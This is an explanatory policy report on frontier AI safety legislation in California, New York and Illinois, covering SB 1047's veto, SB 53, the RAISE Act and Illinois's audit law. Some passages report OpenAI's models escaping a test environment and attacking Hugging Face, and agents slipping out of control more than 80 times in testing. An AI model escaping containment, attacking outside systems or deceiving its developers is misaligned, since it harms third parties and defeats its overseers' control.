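The bill originally required "reasonable assurance" from developers that a model would not cause a catastrophe. An amendment that affected the whole bill required them to take "reasonable care" instead. This standard is familiar from ordinary negligence law and concerns the developer's conduct, while "reasonable assurance" can sound like a guarantee about the outcome.

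Others had also asked for some of these changes. Open-source developers wanted certainty that small modifications would not bring legal duties, and the $10 million floor provided it. The perjury clause had alarmed start-ups. More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter, circulated by the investor Y Combinator, warning that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener disputed that reading, with reason, because perjury requires a wilful falsehood. But as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) pointed out, executives would have been swearing to inherently imprecise risk estimates, and their lawyers would probably have told them to list every conceivable danger.

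Wiener said he made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with legislators and the governor while the state had a large budget deficit, according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* (2024). The article also says the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. That overstates the concession, because the final text still allowed the attorney general to sue over an imminent threat or seek a court order to stop a violation.

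The concessions won over very few opponents. Anthropic (2024) moved furthest, telling Newsom on 21 August that the bill was now about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal, and that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". It said it was not certain of this and did not explicitly ask him to sign. OpenAI came out against the bill the same day. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, and its allies acknowledged that the sponsors had amended the bill in good faith but still asked for a veto.

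The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Assembly roll call reproduced in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* also shows 48 votes in favour. Press releases from Wiener's office gave slightly different totals (49–15 and 29–9), probably because California legislators can add or change votes after the first count. Although the amendments had made the bill milder, the number of senators voting no had risen from one to nine, evidently because three months of lobbying had influenced senators more than the amendments had.

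### Who took which side

The bill's most prominent academic supporters were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI. Fortune (2024) reported that equally well-known researchers opposed it, including Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng of Stanford and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist. Some researchers on both sides had ties to companies. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who predicted that foreign open models would overtake American ones if the bill passed, had co-founded the AI company Databricks. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had helped to launch the bill, advised Elon Musk's xAI. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research institute told KQED that legislators were paying too much attention to existential risk and too little to discrimination.

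Google warned that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", and Meta said it would deter innovation. Musk, by contrast, said California should probably pass the bill, as he had favoured regulating AI for more than 20 years, though he described it as "a tough call".

The most important opposition may have come from Wiener's own party. Eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives, including Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, wrote to Newsom on 15 August with their objections. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed", as Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) reported. London Breed, San Francisco's mayor and usually an ally of Wiener's, wanted more work done on the bill before it became law.

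### How well the objections fit the text

Much of the argument concerned open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and modify them. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that support open-source AI, said they shared the bill's goals but feared it would harm the open-source community. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren argued that nobody would build a business on a model its developer could switch off at any time, and that developers would stop publishing models if they were liable for what strangers did with them.

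The first claim was wrong under the bill's text, because the shutdown duty covered only models and copies that the developer controlled, not those on other people's computers. On liability, the amendments released the original developer from responsibility once someone else had spent heavily on fine-tuning, and also where its model had made no material difference to the harm. In August 2024 no open-weight model was large enough for the bill to cover. But if a later model could help build a biological weapon once someone removed its safeguards, the developer would have had to take such changes into account before release, and anyone can make them to published weights. It is hard to see how publishing that model could have counted as reasonable care. The critics were therefore right that the bill could eventually have stopped some open releases, but only of the dangerous models it was meant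 to target.

Lofgren and Eshoo added that a model released openly in another state would reach Californians through the internet anyway. Wiener answered such warnings by saying that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, so a developer would gain nothing by moving away. Andreessen Horowitz replied that nothing in the bill tied its duties to doing business in California, and this was also true of the final text. A court would probably have had to decide how far the law extended, and the firm was already arguing that it interfered unconstitutionally with trade between states.

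The same firm's warning that the bill would burden start-ups was weaker. It said that many young AI companies had raised well over $100 million to pay for training, but the bill's threshold applied to the cost of training one model, not a company's total funding. The firm also counted at least three existing models as above the bill's compute threshold because they had taken more than 3 × 10^25 operations to train from scratch. The bill used that number for fine-tuning, and its threshold for training was more than three times as high. The firm compared the bill to export controls from the 1990s, whose definition of a supercomputer would now include a smartphone. That is a fair criticism of a compute threshold on its own, but the $100 million test was meant to keep the bill from covering models that had become cheap to train.

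Many opponents called the bill vague. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) went further and said it imposed liability "regardless of culpability", which is hard to reconcile with a text based on reasonable care and unreasonable risk. As Calvin noted, reasonable care is the most common standard in negligence law, and courts routinely apply it to new products. But courts can usually refer to established practice, and AI developers had very little. The bill addressed this by comparing each developer with its peers. That would have exposed a company that did much less than its rivals, but it would have been little help to a court if all of them were careless.

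The complaint that the tests were immature was stronger. Rob Sherman, a Meta executive, wrote in June that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the safety tests the bill required, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Lofgren agreed and noted that the bill referred developers to federal guidance that did not yet exist. Senator Scott Wiener's main reply, in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), was that the large laboratories had already promised to run these tests. They had, but their promises show only that they were willing to try. The later trial with 153 novices was inconclusive, which suggests that Meta and Lofgren were right about how immature the tests were.

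Companies were already relying on poor safety tests when they released models, and without the bill they could do so without showing anyone the results. The weakness of the tests was therefore not in itself a reason to delay the law. Anthropic, which knew first-hand how unreliable the methods were, argued in its August letter that the prospect of liability would give developers a reason to improve them.

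OpenAI opposed the bill almost entirely on the grounds that regulation should be federal. OpenAI (2024) argued that weapons risks are a matter of national security, that federal agencies have the expertise, and that separate state laws would spread scarce specialists too thinly. Wiener said the company had not criticised "a single provision of the bill". This was only a slight exaggeration, since the letter mentioned the safety protocols and the new board mainly to say that they should be left to the federal government. Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally act but doubted that it would, and pointed out that California would have no data privacy law if it had waited for Congress. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), who had defended California's privacy laws against federal override, thought the state should defer in this case. Wiener's doubt has proved justified so far, as Congress has not enacted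 a safety law for frontier models in the more than two years since.

### The reasons Newsom gave

Newsom (2024) rejected several of the opponents' arguments in his veto message. He wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that developers must adopt safety protocols. He disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve. Contrary to OpenAI's main argument, he also thought a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

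Newsom objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power rather than by the risks they posed. He said smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also said it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, because it ignored whether the system was operating in a high-risk setting, making critical decisions or handling sensitive data.

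The point about small models was sound, as OpenAI's o1-mini showed when it came out the same month as the veto. The Government Operations Agency could have lowered the threshold for computing operations, but models that cost less than the $100 million minimum would still have been exempt. The obvious remedy was to cover more models, but that would have included those of the start-ups that the bill's opponents wanted to protect. In a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

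The point about deployment applies less well to SB 1047. EU legislators had already found that rules based on use do not suit general-purpose models. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to assess its model before release and review its precautions once a year, however customers used the model. The bill would not have required a safety case for every basic function.

Newsom also wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science" and referred to guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing. He did not specifically object to the audits, the shutdown duty, the 72-hour deadline or the attorney general's power to sue, and he did not mention open-weight models.

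Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 a year later makes it doubtful that the threshold was the deciding issue. That disclosure law uses the same figure of 10^26 operations and takes no account of where a model is deployed, but it lacks SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases, compulsory audits and liability for catastrophic harm. Newsom may have changed his mind about thresholds, since he had commissioned an expert report on the subject. The simpler reading is that he could accept a size threshold when it triggered only light duties.

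### Political explanations

Others attributed the veto to pressure from the technology industry. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied against the bill, and OpenAI had hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento that spring. A few weeks before the veto, KQED reported signs that the pressure might succeed and noted that Newsom had just signed an agreement with the chip maker Nvidia. Newsom's veto message opened with praise for the state's AI industry, which he said included 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

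None of this proves that lobbying changed Newsom's mind. He had been wary of the bill since at least May, when he told an AI symposium that California could end up in "a perilous position" if it over-regulated or chased "a shiny object". He had also signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the month before the veto. A governor worried about the state's economy could have reached the same decision without being lobbied, although the companies' threats to leave would have added to the worry.

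There is slightly better evidence that the Democrats in Congress influenced Newsom. Lofgren had written to Wiener in August that she supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and the same eight words appear in Newsom's message. Both also described the field as in its infancy. These phrases are common enough that the overlap could be a coincidence, but Lofgren's main demand was for evidence first, and that became a large part of Newsom's case too. She praised the veto.

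Politico suggested that Pelosi opposed the bill because Wiener might run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi denied it and said her position had "nothing to do with elections". Even if the story were true, it would not explain Newsom's opposition.

Neither chamber of the legislature tried to override the veto, which would have taken 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. The bill had passed the Senate with 30 votes and the Assembly with 48, six fewer than an override required there.

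## Disclosure laws in California and New York

After the veto of SB 1047, California stopped trying to define when a model was too dangerous to release and instead required developers to publish how they make that decision. New York passed a stricter bill in June 2025, then rewrote it to match California's. Much of the reasoning for requiring disclosure comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study Newsom had requested that was also published in June 2025.

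### The case for transparency

Three academics led the study: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. They took no position on any bill. They start from the fact that developers know far more about their models than legislators or outside researchers do. Bommasani and colleagues compare AI developers to tobacco companies, whose own research linked smoking to disease long before they admitted it. If legislators had been able to read that research, they would have had grounds to act much sooner.

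The report calls its approach "trust but verify". It recommends third-party assessment as well as disclosure, because a company that only has to publish can choose flattering evidence. Outside researchers have less stake in a good result, but many hesitate to probe a model because the developer's terms of use may let it close their accounts or sue them. The report suggests legal protection for good-faith research. It also proposes an incident reporting system like those for aircraft and medical devices, because even careful tests before release will miss some dangers.

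Senator Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a smaller bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On 9 July he amended it to require the largest developers to publish their safety practices, and his announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, said the amendments drew on the report's recommendations. The final law follows the report on publication, incidents and whistleblowers, but does little about third-party assessment. A version from that summer would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final text only requires developers to describe how they approach the use of outside evaluators. Earlier drafts also let the attorney general update the definitions of who is covered, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but the legislature removed that power.

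### What SB 53 requires

The law applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller developer must still report serious incidents and publish a short transparency report with each new model, including details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer's report must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

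A large developer must also publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* lists ten subjects the framework must cover. They include the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the safeguards the developer applies, how it reviews them before release, and how it manages risks from using a model internally. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It may black out trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must keep the full text for five years.

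The law does not explicitly require any specific test, as Gluck notes, and it sets no limit on acceptable risk. Instead, a developer breaks the law if it violates its own published framework. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Developers report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, the agency that coordinates the state's response to fires and earthquakes. They have 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count as a "critical safety incident":

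- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- theft of or tampering with a model's parameters that leads to death or injury;
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed. However, large developers must also send the Office a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which gives California some information about models they have not released.

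The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. SB 1047 would have covered more people. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrower coverage to late amendments. An engineer on another team who finds a worrying test result would have to rely on California's weaker general whistleblower law.

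Only the attorney general can enforce the publication and reporting duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company that counts as large, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue.

### The votes and the companies

The Assembly passed SB 53 on 12 September 2025 by 57 votes to 7. The Senate agreed to the final text the next day by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists 59 Assembly members in favour, probably because two added their votes after the first count. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Compared with SB 1047, votes against fell from 16 to 7 in the Assembly but only from 9 to 8 in the Senate.

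Anthropic endorsed the bill a few days before the final votes, though it said it would prefer a federal law. It already published much of what SB 53 requires, so the law would require little more of it and would oblige its rivals to publish the same information. OpenAI had urged Newsom in August to let companies meet California's requirements by following federal or European arrangements, and *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) counts it among the bill's opponents. Meta campaigned that year for federal law to override state AI rules, while xAI took no public position on SB 53, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025).

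Industry lobbying had weakened the bill before it passed, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, the most demanding bills across the states have failed, while modest ones that match what companies already do have become law.

### New York's three versions

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It would have required a large developer to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy, implement safeguards and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat its tests. It would also have prohibited the developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Unlike SB 1047, it would not have given victims a new way to recover damages.

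Governor Kathy Hochul objected in December that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it on 19 December after the legislature's leaders agreed to replace most of it with California's rules. In her approval memorandum, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency* (2025), she also promised a new state office to receive incident reports. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry. Meta had opposed the bill through several trade groups, including Tech:NYC.

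The June text remained the law until 27 March 2026, when Hochul signed the chapter amendment. The amendment wrote the agreement into law and set a start date of 1 January 2027.

| | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | RAISE as amended, March 2026 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Same as amended RAISE |
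| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | Not prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then possibly $3 million | $1 million |
| Who can fill in the details | Mainly the legislature | The Department of Financial Services | Mainly the legislature |

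The biggest losses were the ban on dangerous releases and the duty to have safeguards that prevent unreasonable risk. The amendment also replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, which exempts laboratories that sell nothing yet from the main duties. It dropped the June text's coverage of some models made cheaply by distillation, which means training them on a frontier model's outputs. Earlier drafts included outside audits and whistleblower protection, but the final law has neither, according to MultiState.

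The amendment kept the deadline for reporting incidents but narrowed which incidents developers must report. The June text covered the theft of a model, a serious failure of its controls or autonomous behaviour that nobody had requested, if the event gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amendment adopts California's four categories, most of which require actual harm. Developers will therefore have to report fewer events to New York than under the June text, but still sooner than they must report to California.

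The amendment made the law broader in one respect. The June text defined a critical harm as one that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in damage. The final version lowers the number of people to 50, adds models that evade control and, as Gluck points out, drops the requirement that the harm be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. But these definitions matter less because the law no longer forbids creating the risk.

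New York's final law is still stricter than California's in several ways. The 72 hours for reporting an incident begin once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred, even if it is not certain. The Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, can write detailed rules without new legislation. Large developers must file a disclosure statement that names their main owners and renew it every two years. A developer that operates a frontier model without a current statement risks a fine of $1,000 a day.

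It is unclear whether repeat violations carry a higher fine. Gluck, who worked from the bill introduced in January, gives a maximum of $3 million for them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* mentions only a cap of $1 million per violation.

California's law protects whistleblowers, whom New York's does not mention. New York's law exempts university research and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, while California's has neither limit. MultiState suggests that this narrower reach may help New York's law survive a court challenge.

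### One model under six sets of rules

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and finds in its own tests that the model gives meaningful help with a biological weapon. Nobody has misused the model yet. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the training takes about 208 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $417 million, so the model also exceeds the $100 million cost thresholds in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act. If each text were in force, the developer's position would be as follows.

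| Law | Must it hold the model back? | What must it disclose? | Maximum fine for a first violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, if an unreasonable risk remains | A redacted safety protocol to the public, and the full one to the attorney general on request | About $42 million, but only after harm or an imminent threat |
| SB 53 | Only if its own framework says so | A summary of the assessment and its results, when it releases the model | $1 million |
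| RAISE, June 2025 | Yes, if release would create an unreasonable risk | A redacted safety protocol to the public and the state | $10 million |
| RAISE, December 2025 agreement | Only if its own framework says so | Much the same as SB 53 | $1 million |
| RAISE, March 2026 amendment | Only if its own framework says so | Much the same as SB 53, plus a statement of ownership | $1 million |
| EU AI Act | It must reduce the risk, and the Commission can restrict or recall the model | Notice that the model has crossed the threshold and, under the Code of Practice, a full report to the AI Office | About $600 million (3% of turnover) |

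SB 1047 and the June version of RAISE would still have let the developer release the model after adding safeguards that made the remaining risk reasonable. SB 1047 would also have restricted the developer's internal use of the model and exposed the developer to damages if someone used the model in an attack.

Under SB 53, the developer's next step would depend on its own framework. If the framework bars the release of a model with this result until certain safeguards are ready, the developer has to wait. If it requires only that users be monitored, the developer can release the model and monitor them. The test result is not a critical safety incident, so no reporting deadline applies. The developer might even argue that the result falls outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk, because the definition requires "expert-level" help with a weapon and a model can give meaningful help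 below that level.

A developer could also loosen a rule in its framework and release the model before the public saw the new version, because the law allows 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. The developer would then have to defend the change in public, and a plainly bad explanation could be embarrassing. The final RAISE Act works the same way, although the Department of Financial Services could use its rulemaking power to require more detail.

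In the EU, a developer that had signed the Code of Practice could not proceed while the risk was unacceptable under its own risk tiers, and it would normally need independent evaluators. The EU also lets developers choose their own standard, but its regulator can itself test the model and impose a fine 600 times California's maximum.

### California's first year

The large developers have published their frameworks. On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major company to explain how it would comply with California's law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). By July 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had also published or updated fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The index found that these frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked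 numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

SB 53 was only part of the reason for these documents, since the companies were also preparing for the EU's rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, uses the EU's term "systemic risk" in its headings and has the same four risk categories as the EU's Code.

There is no public count of incident reports, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymised annual summary until 2027. In the best-known incident of the year, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents, according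 to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

That outcome follows from the definition, since no deaths or injuries were reported. The state could have called the escape a deception that raised catastrophic risk, but evidently it did not. SB 1047 and the June version of RAISE would probably have required a report, because both covered autonomous behaviour that increased the risk of critical harm. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have gone with the original bill.

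Most public allegations of breaches have come from the Midas Project, a small nonprofit that compares AI companies' conduct with their promises. Its first major complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that, under OpenAI's existing Preparedness Framework, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed the model could not do. Fortune (2026) reported that the company admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous". A court might accept OpenAI's reading, and the company would then benefit from its own unclear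 drafting.

The September allegation is harder to answer. In its newer framework, OpenAI commits to assigning each new model a risk tier for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the published safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra don't include these tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. But the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, one of the dangers SB 53 covers.

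If OpenAI never assessed that risk, it seems to have broken its own framework. If it assessed the risk privately, it should have published a summary when it released the models. It might have a defence if it lawfully redacted the result or assessed the risk under another name, but Forlini reports no such explanation.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards, the kind of conduct SB 53 was written to address. The complaint's cover cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. However, the unfair competition law lets the state sue over breaches of other statutes, so the suit could still rely on SB 53. No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026.

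The complaint also says OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That admission came during an investigation backed by subpoenas, and Bonta says the company still withheld most of the details (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singled the company out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab" and that it would keep sharing information with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Bonta learned the number of incidents through his investigation, and SB 53 had not made it public.

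### Are published promises enough?

Critics object that developers write the rules by which the state judges them. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intent", and that managing catastrophic risk requires proof that a developer's measures work. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough".

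Supporters reply that the laws make published promises enforceable. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety policy mainly risked bad publicity, but now the state can sue. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, likewise told Forlini that companies choose the rules but then "have to follow through". His September complaint is good evidence for the supporters' case, because his small nonprofit could name specific missing assessments just by comparing OpenAI's published documents.

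But enforceability also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer can be fined for skipping a precise test it committed to, but runs little risk if it promised only to "consider appropriate evaluations." The law limits this by requiring frameworks to cover certain subjects, but a framework can cover them vaguely. It is too early to know whether companies are responding this way. The index's finding that some frameworks lack numerical thresholds is consistent with such a response, but the companies' earlier voluntary policies were often vague too.

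The law's defenders also say it was meant to produce evidence for later, stronger rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, calls SB 53 "a critical first step" for this reason. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, also helped write the 2025 California report, so *Trust but Verify* isn't a detached assessment. Even so, it says the state needs better outside evaluation and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

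The Hugging Face case supports that second point. A law meant to gather evidence should have captured an event in which a developer lost control of its models and learned of it from the victim. By August OpenAI itself was asking California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to expand incident reporting and to consider making independent verification mandatory (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The agencies' recommendations were due on 16 November, the same day Bonta sued.

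## Independent audits in Illinois and other states

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It is the first American law that requires frontier developers to hire outside auditors. In September, Newsom told California's agencies to consider making independent verification mandatory.

Legislators in other states had tried to require audits and failed. California's SB 1047 included an audit clause but was vetoed, and legislators removed the audit clause from SB 53 before the final vote. They also removed audits from bills on companion chatbots and health care software, and by July 2026 the state had enacted no audit requirement for AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). New York dropped an audit clause from the RAISE Act, which the NYU Stern Center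 for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes to heavy influence from industry.

The California committee quoted a letter in which the state's Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". They said it had no standard procedures, no rules to hold auditors to account and too few resources for complex audits. The committee thought these gaps, rather than a lack of interest, had kept audits out of the law.

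### What the Illinois law requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The same developers have the main duties in California and New York. The duty to publish and follow a frontier AI framework also starts in 2028. Other duties, such as reporting incidents within 72 hours and filing a yearly statement of ownership, begin on 1 January 2027.

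The law's requirements for independence are mainly financial. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The law does not define "financial interest". Shares in the developer would clearly count, but a large consulting contract might not. The developer picks the auditor, and no state body licenses auditors or approves the choice. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

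The developer must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents published with redactions. The developer may make the auditor read them on its premises, restrict note-taking and forbid copying. The law does not mention access to the models, so an auditor that wanted to run its own tests might have to argue that a model counts as necessary material.

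The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. As in California, the developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. Those two offices can ask to see the report, but the developer may redact that version too. The state may therefore learn little more from an audit than the public does, unless the attorney general obtains the full text in an investigation.

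A developer that fails to hire an auditor, publish the report or follow its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. Only the attorney general can sue. The law sets no penalty for an auditor that overlooks a breach. Developers may follow an equivalent federal rule instead, but Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the rule would also have to require audits at least as rigorous as those in Illinois.

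### Whether the audit asks if a model is safe

The auditor checks compliance with one section of the law, which requires the developer to publish a framework, follow it and disclose its risk assessments. The auditor does not judge whether the framework is strict enough, which SB 1047's auditors would probably have had to do.

Scott Wisor, the policy director of Secure AI, helped shape the Illinois bill. He conceded to Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, that a company could do everything in its framework and have the evaluator confirm it, "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world". He wants a later law to let outsiders judge when a model is ready for release.

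One provision could require auditors to examine evidence of a model's dangers as well as whether the company completed each step. The section they check also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. To check that rule, an auditor would have to compare the developer's public statements about a model's dangers with the developer's own test results, though the auditor still would not be certifying that the model is safe.

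Even a narrow audit could settle disputes that published documents leave unresolved. For example, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had skipped the risk assessments that the Midas Project found missing or had only failed to publish them, but an auditor with access to internal records could. However, the duty to report incidents is in a different section, so an auditor would not necessarily look for incidents that a developer had failed to report to the state.

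According to NYU Stern, audits are also limited because nobody can audit a vague promise, such as one framework's statement that "we may also solicit external expert input". Audits may even add to the incentive to promise less, because auditors can find more breaches of a precise framework.

### Why almost nobody voted against it

The Senate passed the bill on 21 May 2026 after four floor amendments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). The website Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reports votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. All five senators who voted no were Republicans.

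The sponsors, Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, based the bill on the California and New York laws. They kept the definitions, the thresholds and most of the duties, and added the audit. Didech had already proposed audits in the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a wider bill that also dealt with chatbots and child protection.

Because the Illinois bill copied much of two other states' laws, companies had already prepared for nearly everything in it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicted that developers already complying in those states would face no significant new spending for more than a year. The similarity also let supporters present the bill as part of a common standard. Legislators estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market.

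Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the bill before it passed (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). OpenAI still preferred a federal law, but Caitlin Niedermeyer, of its global affairs team, told a Senate committee in April that matching laws in the three states could "help create a de facto national direction of travel".

Anthropic had been moving towards supporting compulsory audits for some time. In 2024 it wanted industry, government and academics to develop third-party testing gradually. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for much stricter oversight than the Illinois audit, writing that governments should regulate frontier models like aircraft, with compulsory testing and the power to block a release.

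Trade associations opposed the audit. Ninia Linero of TechNet told a committee that private firms would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress also objected that the requirement was premature. But two leading developers had endorsed the audit, which made it hard to argue that it was unworkable for such companies, and the 2028 start date gave everyone time to prepare.

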